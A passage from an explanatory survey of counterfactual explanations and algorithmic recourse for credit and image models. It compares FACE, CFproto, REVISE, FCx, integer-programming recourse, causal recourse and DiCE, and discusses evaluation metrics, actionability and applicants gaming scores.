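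| | Valid | Features changed | Distance from applicant | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, linear model | 86% | 5.9 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Wachter et al., linear model | 100% | 7.7 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| FACE, neural network | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Wachter et al., neural network | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

FACE's counterfactuals were about three times as far from the applicants but closer to real cases, a trade-off FACE was designed to make. They still changed about six features, well above Keane and Smyth's limit. On COMPAS, a dataset of bail applicants, both methods changed one feature, and with the linear model FACE's counterfactuals were farther from real cases. Ahmed and colleagues report no result for FACE on Adult, a census dataset, and their 27 methods do not include Keane and Smyth's.

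Storing the links takes a lot of memory because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of cases, so 10,000 past customers require 100 million entries. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore runs FACE on only a sample of the data, which leaves fewer possible destinations and fewer steps between them. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) extends the idea by combining path search with a Bayesian network, a model of how features depend on one another.

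### What it costs to rely on real cases

All these methods need past cases, preferably the model's training data. Keane and Smyth assume such cases are available, which is reasonable for a bank explaining its own decisions. An outside auditor who can only run the model could not use the method. A bank with few past customers, or customers who are all alike, would also have little to copy from.

Explanations based on real past cases can also expose private data. The simplest version of NICE returns another person's complete record, and so does FACE. Both therefore lack an advantage that Wachter and colleagues saw in counterfactuals, which is that they contain no data about other customers. Brughmans and colleagues likewise write that counterfactuals can explain decisions without disclosing private data. Removing the name from a record may not be enough if it describes a 61-year-old with an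 unusual job in a small town. Keane and Smyth's method discloses less, since it copies at most two values from any one person and combines them with the applicant's own, but a rare value could still identify someone.

The matching tolerance is a less visible weakness. A wider tolerance lets the method store more pairs as templates, but the two cases in a pair also differ slightly in features that the method treats as equal. With 20 features, these small differences can add up and may partly explain why the two cases received different decisions. The method copies only the one or two large differences, so the candidate may fail to change the decision. A candidate that succeeds changes at most two features, because the applicant's other values stay the same.

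The result is also still partly synthetic, because each value comes from a real record but the combination may not. No customer of the invented bank is 28, earns £47,000 and owes £7,000, although such a person could easily exist. If the bank also recorded years in the job, the method might copy 15 years from a customer aged 45 into the 28-year-old's counterfactual, which would then require her to have started work at 13. Running the model on this candidate would show that the decision changes, but not that the combination is unrealistic.

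## Steering towards typical cases of the desired class: CFproto

A search that uses no real cases can produce even less realistic results than the case-based method. Wachter and colleagues admit this risk in their own method, because the same kind of search produces the adversarial perturbations that fool image classifiers. The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they warn that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. They think counterfactuals for images will not be reliable explanations until researchers know more about what characterises real images.

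Van Looveren and Klaise, of the London software company Seldon, describe a similar problem with ordinary features. A model values a house at less than £500,000, and the owner asks what would have to change for it to be worth more. The search changes only the number of bedrooms, adding enough to raise the valuation above £500,000. With only this change, the house still looks fairly normal among houses in general, but it looks odd among those worth more than £500,000, which usually have more floor area too. Their method, CFproto, therefore pulls the search towards typical members of the desired class.

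### The loss, one term at a time

Like Wachter et al.'s method, CFproto changes the input in small steps to reduce a loss. The full loss has five terms:

c × prediction loss + β × L1 distance + squared L2 distance + autoencoder loss + prototype loss

The *prediction loss* is the model's probability for the original class minus its highest probability for any other class. If a model gives an image a 70% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 3, the loss is 0.5. It falls to 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A setting called κ can require the new class to lead by a margin, but it is 0 in the experiments.

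The two distances together form an *elastic net*. L1 keeps the number of changes low, and squared L2 discourages very large ones. At every step, the program also resets any change smaller than β (0.1 in the experiments) to zero.

The prediction loss, the elastic net and the autoencoder loss all come from the Contrastive Explanation Method. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method to explain a classification by what is absent as well as what is present. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The missing symptoms are *pertinent negatives*. For one image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short stroke at the top that would turn it into a 5. The method finds a small addition that changes the class, whereas SEDC finds a small removal. It also finds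 *pertinent positives*, minimal parts of the input that are enough on their own to produce the same classification.

To keep the additions realistic, Dhurandhar and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, the *encoding*, and the decoder rebuilds an approximate version of the input from it. Training adjusts both parts to bring the rebuilt versions close to the originals. Because the encoding is too short to hold every detail, the network learns the regularities of its training data and tends to rebuild an input less accurately the less it resembles that data. The autoencoder loss is the squared difference between the counterfactual and its rebuilt version, multiplied by a weight.

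This penalises inputs unlike the training data, but does not account for which class they resemble. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's examples, changing a few pixels made the classifier label a 5 as a 3, but the autoencoder still rebuilt the altered image as a clear 5. The *prototype loss* addresses this by measuring the squared distance between the counterfactual and a prototype of the desired class, again multiplied by a weight.

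### Finding the prototype

With an encoder, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of the training data and group the cases by the class it gives them.
2. Encode the input and every case in the sample.
3. In each class other than the original one, average the K encodings closest to the input's. This average is the class's prototype.
4. Choose the closest of these prototypes as the target.
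5. Adjust the input to reduce the loss, checking the class at each step. Of all the versions that received a different class, return the one with the smallest elastic-net distance.

K was 5 in the main experiment with digits, so a prototype represents the five members of a class most like the input, not the whole class. Averaging over more members improved the results up to a point, but averaging over all of them made the results worse.

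Small tables of data often need no encoder. The second version of CFproto stores each class in a *k-d tree*, an index that splits the cases by one feature after another to find close neighbours quickly. CFproto takes the k-th nearest case in each of the other classes and uses the closest of these as the prototype. With k set to 1, the prototype is the nearest unlike neighbour. NICE copies that neighbour's values one at a time, whereas CFproto pulls all the features towards them at once.

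Suppose a model values a house, in thousands of pounds, at 30 × bedrooms + floor area in square metres + 270, and the owner wants a valuation of at least £500,000.

| | Bedrooms | Floor area | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's house | 3 | 80 m² | £440,000 |
| More bedrooms only | 5 | 80 m² | £500,000 |
| Nearest house above the threshold | 5 | 140 m² | £560,000 |
| Halfway to that house | 4 | 110 m² | £500,000 |

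If the prototype loss dominates, the search moves in roughly a straight line towards the neighbouring house and reaches £500,000 halfway. Four bedrooms in 110 square metres is more believable than five in 80, but it changes two features instead of one. A point between two real cases can still be unrealistic, since there may be no real cases near it.

### Putting categories on a line

A search that works in small steps needs a measure of distance between categories. Mothilal and colleagues treat every change of category as equally large, but CFproto estimates a distance for each pair. One of its two formulas compares how the model classifies people in each category. If a lender's model approves 60% of homeowners, 55% of tenants and 20% of people who live with their parents, the distance between homeowners and tenants is 0.1 (0.05 for approvals plus 0.05 for refusals), and the distance between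 homeowners and people who live with their parents is 0.8. The other formula compares the other features of the people in each category, so two levels of education are close if the people who have them are otherwise similar.

Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then helps turn these distances into one number per category. The search changes that number like any other, and the program converts it back to the nearest category before running the model. One number per category cannot always preserve the distances. For example, three occupations that all differ equally from one another cannot be equally far apart on a line.

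Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate this on the Adult census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The second formula put the education levels in a sensible order, which ranking them by frequency did not. The paper includes one counterfactual for this dataset but no measurements of speed, realism or sparsity.

### Dropping the prediction loss

At each step, the search works out how the loss would change if each feature moved slightly. A program with access to a neural network's weights can calculate this for all features at once. Without that access, it has to raise and lower each feature slightly and run the model both times. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, so each step takes 1,568 runs.

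Only the prediction loss requires these runs, because the other terms don't involve the model's output. The prototype belongs to another class, so moving towards it will usually change the decision anyway. CFproto can therefore leave out the prediction loss and run the model just once per step, to check the class. For a model it could only query, this cut the time for 100 steps from 54.6 to 0.53 seconds.

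However, the model then has no influence on the direction of each step. If the neighbouring house also had a larger garden, the search would enlarge the owner's garden too, even though garden size does not affect the valuation. The resulting counterfactual would be valid but would include a useless change.

### IM1, IM2 and the original results

Van Looveren and Klaise call a counterfactual "interpretable" if it lies close to the training data, and especially to the training data of its new class. They introduced two measures of this, which use separate autoencoders for each class. Lower is better for both:

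- **IM1** is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the new class, divided by that of one trained only on the original class. A value below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like the new class.
- **IM2** is the squared difference between two reconstructions of the counterfactual, one by the new class's autoencoder and one by an autoencoder trained on all classes, divided by the sum of the counterfactual's absolute values.

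The 5 that the classifier classified as a 3 had an IM1 of 1.81. With the prototype loss, the search instead produced a more recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04.

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and produced 1,500 counterfactuals for each version of the loss. The second used k-d trees on breast tumour data, with 30 features per tumour and a model that labels each one benign or malignant. This second experiment tested only 19 tumours, five times each. All versions in the table include the elastic net.

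| Other terms in the loss | Seconds | Steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | | | | |
| Prediction | 13.1 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.4 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.1 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.3 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| Prototype | 1.9 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.0 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |
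| **Breast tumours** | | | | |
| Prediction | 2.7 | 2,752 | 2.07 | 0.765 |
| Prediction, prototype | 0.35 | 253 | 0.94 | 0.147 |
| Prototype | 0.22 | 182 | 0.88 | 0.141 |

The prototype made the search much faster and improved both scores. Adding the autoencoder loss to the prototype version made both scores worse. Even the best version for digits had an average IM1 above 1, so many of its counterfactuals probably still looked more like the original digit than the new one. The versions with a prototype also mostly did better in a statistical test that compared the counterfactuals with real digits without using IM1 or IM2.

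The loss without a prototype gave the sparsest results in both experiments. Sparsity here means a small elastic-net distance, which combines the number of changes with their size. For the tumours, some of the sparsity lost by adding a prototype was reasonable. The data describe ten properties of cell nuclei, such as radius, and record a mean, an error and a worst value for each. The prototype led to more changed values, but a larger share of them belonged to the same property. If the worst radius in a sample rises, the mean radius should normally rise too, so a counterfactual that changes only one of them is sparse but less plausible.

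### What a low score is worth

Later researchers disagree about which of the two measures to trust. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, tested both on real digits from the desired class and random images from a different dataset. IM1 separated the two groups but IM2 did not, so they stopped using IM2. Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEx*, show digits made by CFproto that look less realistic than those made by their own method but have much lower (better) IM1 scores, while IM2 ranks them correctly.

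In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found faults in both IM1 and IM2. An almost black image got a better IM2 score than a recognisable 8, probably because an empty image is easy to rebuild. One counterfactual got an IM1 score twice as good as that of another that looked equally realistic. The scores also depend on how the researcher scales the pixels. The same CFproto digits had an average IM2 of 0.005 with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.019 with values from 0 to 1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still includes both measures but notes that they have caveats.

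CFproto did poorly in some of these tests. Schut and colleagues compared it with JSMA, an adversarial attack that is not designed to produce realistic examples. The two had almost the same IM1 on digits, 1.12 for CFproto and 1.11 for JSMA, and JSMA scored better on breast tumours and house prices. CFproto's IM1 for the tumours was 2.81, although Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.94 with the same terms in the loss. Schut's group used the original software and settings, and also tried a test set of 19 tumours, but did not reproduce the earlier result. The group was promoting a rival method, and for digits it chose the target class at random from a list, which is harder than letting CFproto pick the nearest class.

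Hvilshøj and colleagues also ran each counterfactual through a second classifier. Adversarial changes tend to exploit weaknesses of one model, so a second model should recognise the new class more often if the change is meaningful. The table gives their results for photographs of faces. The last column covers only the valid counterfactuals.

| | Valid | IM1 | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
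| Wachter et al. | 96% | 0.98 | 83% |
| CFproto | 81% | 0.99 | 33% |
| Generative method | 99% | 1.03 | 90% |

The three methods have similar IM1 scores, and the generative method's is the worst, although its faces looked the most realistic. CFproto had the lowest agreement on digits too, at about 38%. The group that ran the comparison also developed the generative method and used it to explain a different kind of network, so the comparison does not prove that the generative method is better. But CFproto is meant to avoid adversarial changes, so its low agreement is a problem. The researchers also judged that its images usually looked no better than those from Wachter et al.'s method.

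The way CFproto uses its encoder may partly explain this. An encoding leaves out detail, so a change to that detail can flip the classifier's decision without affecting the prototype loss. CFproto favours such changes because it returns the smallest change that flipped the decision, rather than the one closest to the prototype.

Sometimes no good encoder is available. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder on two of their three datasets. One, a set of brain scans, was too small to train it. The other described a company's invoices, where any permitted combination of values seemed reasonable, so the autoencoder wasn't needed to exclude unrealistic ones.

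### Searching inside a generative model

CFproto changes the original features and uses the encoder as a guide. Generative methods instead produce the counterfactual with a model that has learned to create realistic cases. Many of them use a *variational autoencoder*, which is trained so that new points in the space of encodings also decode into plausible cases.

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced REVISE in the same month that CFproto appeared. REVISE encodes the applicant's data, moves the encoding in small steps, and stops when the decoded version gets the desired decision. A distance term keeps the result close to the original data.

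Their credit example shows how this affects sparsity. With a neural network, REVISE changed seven features of a customer predicted to default, whereas Ustun and colleagues' method, used with a linear model, changed two. One of those two changes raised the customer's latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which Joshi and colleagues consider unrealistic. But REVISE's counterfactual is inconsistent, because its largest bill in six months is 1,549 while its most recent bill is 2,060. Joshi and colleagues suggest avoiding this by searching the original features under constraints, with the generative model as a penalty, which is close to what the Contrastive Explanation Method does.

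Speed is another reason to use a generative model. CFproto starts a new search for every input, while Labaien and colleagues train an autoencoder once to turn any digit into any other. In the same test, the autoencoder took 0.14 seconds per counterfactual and CFproto took 17.4 seconds, with about the same average IM1.

The most recent method, *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), also trains its generator in advance. The generator is a variational autoencoder whose loss penalises seven things, including large changes, many changed features and counterfactuals in sparsely populated regions. One penalty enforces rules that the user writes, for example that a person who gains a higher level of education must also get older. Another discourages combinations that conflict with causal links an algorithm has inferred from the data. Features that nobody can change, such as race, keep their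 original values.

The FCx paper compares FCx with ten other methods, but not with CFproto. The table shows some of the results on Folktables, a census dataset with nine features. The last column gives the share of counterfactuals that obey the rule about age and education.

| | Valid | Features changed | Obey the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanation Method | 55% | 0.6 | 58% |
| REVISE | 100% | 4.8 | 40% |
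| C-CHVAE | 100% | 4.9 | 28% |
| FCx | 100% | 5.0 | 84% |

C-CHVAE, a 2020 method by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, aims for counterfactuals that are not outliers and remain connected to real cases. It changed about as many features as REVISE and FCx. On law-school data, 95% of FCx's counterfactuals obeyed the corresponding rule, compared with about 70% for REVISE and C-CHVAE.

This test favours FCx, because Markou and colleagues trained it on the rule they used for scoring. The inferred causal links also helped, since without them the share of counterfactuals on Folktables that satisfied the rule fell from 84% to 71%. About one in six of FCx's counterfactuals on Folktables broke the rule, although Markou and colleagues write that FCx guarantees feasibility, because training penalises violations but does not forbid them. FCx also changed five of the nine features on average, even with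 a penalty on the number of changes.

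## Turning a counterfactual into advice a person can follow

People can seldom change one feature and leave all the others alone. FCx deals with one instance of this problem through its rule that a person who gains a higher level of education must also get older. Another instance arises with the invented lender that counts years in the job. It refused an applicant who earns £30,000, has been in her job for two years and owes £10,000, and the nearest counterfactual was an income of £50,000. If she moves to an employer who pays her that much and applies again, the lender refuses her a second time because her years in the job have gone back to zero.

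| | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | £30,000 | 2 | £10,000 | −1.0 | refuse |
| The counterfactual | £50,000 | 2 | £10,000 | 0 | grant |
| New job at £50,000 | £50,000 | 0 | £10,000 | −0.2 | refuse |
| New job at £54,000 | £54,000 | 0 | £10,000 | 0 | grant |
| Pay rise after two more years | £46,000 | 4 | £10,000 | 0 | grant |

The explanation was accurate, because she would have got the loan with an income of £50,000 and two years in the job. But she could not have reached that combination by changing jobs. She would have needed £54,000 from a new employer, or only £46,000 if she had waited two years for a pay rise.

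### Features and actions

Barocas and colleagues argue that features do not map neatly onto actions. An applicant who hears that a higher income would help could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these affects her other features differently. The right advice also depends on timing. Suppose either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the job would be enough. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait. If she needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, income may be the right feature to mention.

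Sparse explanations make this problem worse. If the explanation mentions only income, the applicant can't tell that the lender also counts years in the job, so she doesn't know to protect them. Ustun and colleagues suggest either listing the features that must not change or asking for slightly more than the minimum, as a buffer. If the lender had quoted £54,000 from the start, its advice would still have worked even if she changed jobs.

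A person who moves a feature in the right direction may still end up worse off. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long overshoots. They also point out that lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. An applicant may follow the advice, get a loan at a high rate and never learn that a different change would have got her a low one.

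### What a change costs

A search for the nearest counterfactual uses distance as a proxy for effort. Dividing by the MAD puts money and years on one scale, but that scale comes from the lender's data, so it doesn't measure how hard each change is for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice, even though neither change is easier for her at one lender than at the other.

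The effort also differs between people. A nurse on a union pay scale and a freelance designer face different obstacles to earning another £5,000, and a measure computed from everyone's incomes cannot reflect that difference.

Following a recommendation can help or harm a person in ways the model doesn't account for. Barocas and colleagues describe a person considering a move to a job with better health insurance. If a lender advises him to stay longer with his current employer, he can follow the advice only by giving up the better insurance. A higher income improves much more than access to credit, so it may be worth pursuing even when a different change would get the loan with less effort.

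### Searching only among possible changes

Ustun and colleagues build some of these limits into the search. Their method is for linear classifiers and works as follows:

1. Mark the features that the person cannot change, such as age, and leave them fixed.
2. For every other feature, list the allowed changes. The number of credit cards can fall from 5 to 3 but not to 0.5, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.
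3. Give each allowed change a cost.
4. Find the cheapest combination, with at most one change per feature, that gets the desired decision.

The last step is an *integer programme*, related to the mixed-integer programme that Russell uses. Each allowed change is either on or off, and the solver searches for the lowest-cost combination. Since the costs are fixed in advance, they can follow any pattern. For example, each further £1,000 of income could have a higher cost than the one before. The solver took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments.

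If no combination works, the solver returns a proof, or certificate, that the model gives the person no recourse. For a simple linear model, one can check the result by hand. Suppose the second lender's applicant could earn at most £40,000, stay in her job for at most two more years and pay off all her debts. Doing all three would bring her score to −0.1, so nothing she can do will get her the loan. If she could earn up to £42,000, the only plan that would work is to take all three changes to their limits.

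The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the limits set on the features. Ustun and colleagues prove that if features have no upper or lower bounds, a linear model with even one changeable feature gives everybody recourse, because a large enough change, such as earning millions more, would always reverse the decision. They recommend loose limits to avoid falsely certifying that someone has no recourse, and rely on the cost function to reveal when the required changes are unrealistic.

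To audit a model, they define the cost as the largest move in any feature, measured in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means that every successful plan moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. For advice, they use a second measure, which gives a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income about six and a half times the cost of a move from the 50th to the 55th. (The formula as printed gives increases a negative cost, so they presumably mean its absolute value.) Both measures come from the distribution of the data and by default treat one percentile as equally hard to gain in every feature, so Barocas and colleagues' objection about effort applies to both.

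The solver can also produce a list of options, which Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*. After finding the easiest plan, it excludes that combination of features and searches again. Later plans can still change income together with debts, whereas Russell's rule would hold income at its original value once the first counterfactual had changed it.

### Three credit experiments from the first recourse study

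Ustun and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, using logistic regression, a type of linear classifier. For the first dataset, which covered 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained several models with different penalties for using many features. The penalty hardly affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse. With small penalties every customer had recourse, while with larger ones some had none, and the median cost for the others rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The most accurate model left some customers without recourse, but other models were almost as accurate and left nobody without it. Those customers lacked recourse because of a feature that recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

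In the second experiment, they trained a model without anyone under 35, since young adults are often missing from real credit data. They compared it with a model trained on everyone, setting both to approve 10% of people. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 with the model that left them out and 0.14 with the model trained on everyone.

The third experiment used the German Credit dataset and a model that did not include gender. The difficulty of recourse could still differ between men and women with similar predicted risk. One option for a woman who had applied for $7,432 over 36 months was to ask for $912 over seven months and get a telephone. This meets the definition of recourse, but a person who needs $7,432 might not consider it recourse.

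These experiments showed that ordinary choices in building a model can remove recourse without anyone noticing. They did not test whether people could carry out the plans. The method also assumes that a person can make each change without affecting the rest, so it would have given the second lender's applicant the same £50,000 figure.

### From altered inputs to interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that people can learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there. They propose searching for the *action* that takes the least effort and working out how it affects all the features.

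This requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. In their main example, a bank lends if salary plus five times the account balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, for a total of $200,000. Counterfactuals that change a single feature require either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount. The effect of a pay rise then takes three steps to calculate:

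1. **Abduction:** Work out the personal amount from the applicant's record. It is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. **Action:** Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. **Prediction:** Recalculate whatever depends on salary. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough. The applicant would have needed a rise of $25,000 only if she had stopped saving. Ignoring the causal link would have made her do more than necessary, and in the job-change example, ignoring a causal link means she doesn't get the loan.

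Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who makes the changes listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to end up with exactly the input it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others. They also prove that, with the correct causal model, the action requiring the least effort never takes more effort than one taken from a counterfactual. In their experiment on the German Credit dataset, the counterfactual for one 32-year-old man was to wait six years. The causal method instead recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 applicants, advice taken from counterfactuals required more effort on average than the causal method's advice, by 39% with logistic regression and 65% with a decision tree.

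These figures depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues chose the causal links between features themselves and fitted the equations by linear regression. They then used the same equations to calculate the effects of each action, without having anyone try the advice.

The approach also distinguishes between whether a feature can change and whether a person can change it directly, which lists of fixed features do not. A credit score, for example, can change, but a person can change it only through things like savings. An action may also add to what would happen anyway instead of replacing it. Someone who borrows from her family to increase her bank balance can still save part of her salary.

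The basic method still does not easily handle a change of job. It treats each action as a change to one feature, followed by its consequences, but a new job changes both income and years in the job at once. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work. To give correct advice, a lender would have to include "change jobs" as a separate action and know how it affects every feature.

### When it is safe to ignore causes

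Wachter and colleagues rightly argue that a person checking her records for errors can do without a causal model, which is hard to build. Suppose the second lender's applicant already earns £50,000 but the lender has recorded £30,000 by mistake. Correcting the entry does not change her years in the job, so the corrected record is exactly the counterfactual and she gets the loan. A causal model would add nothing, and could mislead her if it adjusted entries that were already correct. This reasoning assumes that errors are independent, which is less safe if the lender has mixed up two people's files, because many entries will then be wrong together.

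The defence also holds for understanding a decision and largely holds for contesting it. A person who wants to know whether the model used her age is asking about the model, so the answer doesn't depend on what causes what in her life.

It fails for the third aim, changing the outcome next time. Wachter and colleagues nearly concede this when they suggest calculating the effect of a change in income together with a change in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic world. That calculation needs at least a rough idea of how careers affect income and the other features. Karimi and colleagues still recommend counterfactuals for auditing data and testing models, and object only to using them as instructions. They admit that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that methods without one still make causal assumptions, either that features are independent or that people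 can change one feature and keep the others fixed without effort.

### Giving the person a choice

Lenders can avoid some of this difficulty by offering several counterfactuals and letting the applicant choose. DiCE searches for a whole set at once. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets it out, DiCE minimises

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

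The first two terms play the same roles as in Wachter and colleagues' loss. The third measures how much the counterfactuals in a set differ, and DiCE subtracts it so that more varied sets have a lower loss. This term is a determinant, a single number calculated from a table of how similar each pair of counterfactuals is. For two counterfactuals at distance *d* from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², so two identical suggestions score 0. With distances in MADs, as before, a pair suggesting incomes of £50,000 and £51,000 scores 0.17, while a pair suggesting either an income of £50,000 or ten more years in the job scores 0.98.

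The second and third terms conflict, because suggestions that are all close to the applicant are also close to one another. Mothilal and Tan give default weights of 0.5 for closeness and 1 for diversity, which a user can change.

For the second lender's applicant, a diverse set might offer an income of £50,000, ten more years in her job, or an income of £40,000 with five more years. The main advantage of a set over a single suggestion is that she can choose based on her circumstances, such as a coming promotion or a move for her partner's work, without telling the lender about them. But each option still describes a combination of features. If she picks the first and changes jobs to reach £50,000, her years in the job restart from zero and the lender will refuse her as before. Diversity also only means that the options are far apart, and she may not be able to achieve any of them.

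Beretta's doctoral thesis, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), leaves even more of the judgement to the user. Beretta argues that cost is subjective and presents Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool that lets people change the features themselves and explore the results. It relies on users, rather than built-in constraints, to rule out unrealistic changes. An applicant would discover the problem with changing jobs before she resigned if she remembered to set her years in the job to zero.

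The thesis also adds time to causal recourse, on the grounds that actions take time to have an effect and that ignoring this can put disadvantaged groups at a greater disadvantage. In the job example, the applicant will qualify after all if she stays in her new job at £50,000 for two years with the same debts, though whether that helps depends on why she wanted the loan.

### Asking people what they can change

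Another approach is to ask applicants what they can change before searching for a counterfactual. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) distinguish features that a person cannot change from those that she would find hard to change. They suggest that applicants first sort the features into these groups and then rank or score the changeable ones by difficulty.

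To see how personal limits affect the advice, the researchers used simulated loan data modelled on German Credit, in which people can in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and repayment period. They then let each person change fewer of these features, chosen at random. One method used the complete causal equations and allowed only plausible results, meaning records at least as common in the data as the person's own. The other, iCARMA, is a neural network that produces advice much faster but encourages plausible results without guaranteeing them.

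| Features each person can change | Complete causal knowledge: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Even with perfect causal knowledge, there was valid and plausible advice for only about half the people who could change two features. iCARMA made suggestions for nearly all of them, but more than half of those suggestions led to unusual records. A lender that assumes everyone can change all four features would report success for 96% of applicants and overlook the lack of good advice for people who can change only two.

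Rankings restricted the search less. Without them, iCARMA advised 85% of people to change the feature they would find hardest to change. With them, the figure was 3%, although iCARMA's plausibility fell to 53%. A ranking cannot show whether changing the last feature on the list is impossible or just unpleasant, so Budde and colleagues recommend asking about both.

Budde and colleagues also gave different groups different limits on what they could change. In one test, race had no effect on any feature or on the decision, but white people were far more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while others could mostly change only the loan amount and repayment period. The advice differed in cost and plausibility between the groups, and non-white women were affected most. The researchers invented these limits to show what an audit could miss, and they sampled all the study's preferences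 instead of asking real applicants, so the results do not measure how large such differences are in practice.

An applicant who answers the lender's questions gives up some privacy, and the lender might use her answers against her. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering whether the law should require lenders to act in the applicant's interest when they give such advice, as lawyers must for their clients.

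Applicants may also hold back facts that the model would use, so for some the easiest change may be to send in a missing document. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, describe someone who is refused credit after applying with only basic information, because the rest is private or takes time to collect. Their method chooses which fact to request next by weighing how much it would add to the explanation against the burden of supplying it. The order matters because a feature that looks irrelevant can become useful once another is known. They report that on seven datasets the method needed substantially fewer features than existing methods, with similar accuracy and more actionable advice. It can also attach a statistical guarantee to advice based on an incomplete record, which helps a person decide whether to act on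 it or supply more information first.

### Better prospects or only a better score

The applicant who moved to a job at £50,000 was 0.2 points short, and clearing her £10,000 debt would add 0.2. She could pay it off from her new salary, which would leave her better able to repay a loan. Or she could borrow £10,000 from her brother to settle the recorded debt, and owe as much as before. If the lender doesn't know about the brother, her record and score would be the same either way.

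Barocas and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. The lender has in mind one way to change a feature, but the applicant can find others. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) concerns advice meant to improve both the score and the real outcome.

Sometimes the advice amounts to gaming the model. Having a telephone, as in the German Credit example, may go along with reliable repayment, but buying one is unlikely to make anybody more reliable. In Ustun and colleagues' second experiment, one suggested change for a 28-year-old was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model had presumably picked up a quirk in the data, which led the solver to suggest a change that nobody should make, even if it works.

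Ustun and colleagues suggest a test for this. An auditor can calculate the cost of recourse twice, first allowing changes only to features that affect creditworthiness, such as income, and then also allowing changes to easily manipulated features, such as social media activity. If the second cost is much lower, manipulating those features makes it much easier to get a favorable decision.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu expect their method to leave less room for gaming because it selects features that are more relevant to the decision. They look for the outcome's *Markov blanket*, the set of features that together contain all the information in the data about that outcome. But relevance is not enough, because this set includes effects of the outcome as well as causes. If careful people tend to keep a savings account, having one helps to predict repayment, but opening one does not make a person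 careful.

Gaming does not always harm the applicant. Every model refuses some people who would have repaid, and for them a change that affects only the score corrects a mistake. Someone who really is likely to default has more to lose, because she gets a loan she cannot afford. The lender loses too and may retrain the model, so the same advice no longer works for the next person.

A causal model of the features is not enough to distinguish advice that makes a person more likely to repay from advice that only raises her score. Karimi and colleagues' equations describe how an action changes her record and, through it, her score, but not whether she will repay. To recommend only real improvements, a lender would also have to know what causes people to repay, and records of past loans mostly show which features are correlated with repayment.

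## Checking the result: validity, sparsity, plausibility and survival after retraining

Researchers usually check counterfactuals by calculation, because it would take years to find out whether refused applicants who follow them get their loans. They run a method on a set of refused cases and average a few measures over the results.

### Four formulas and what each one misses

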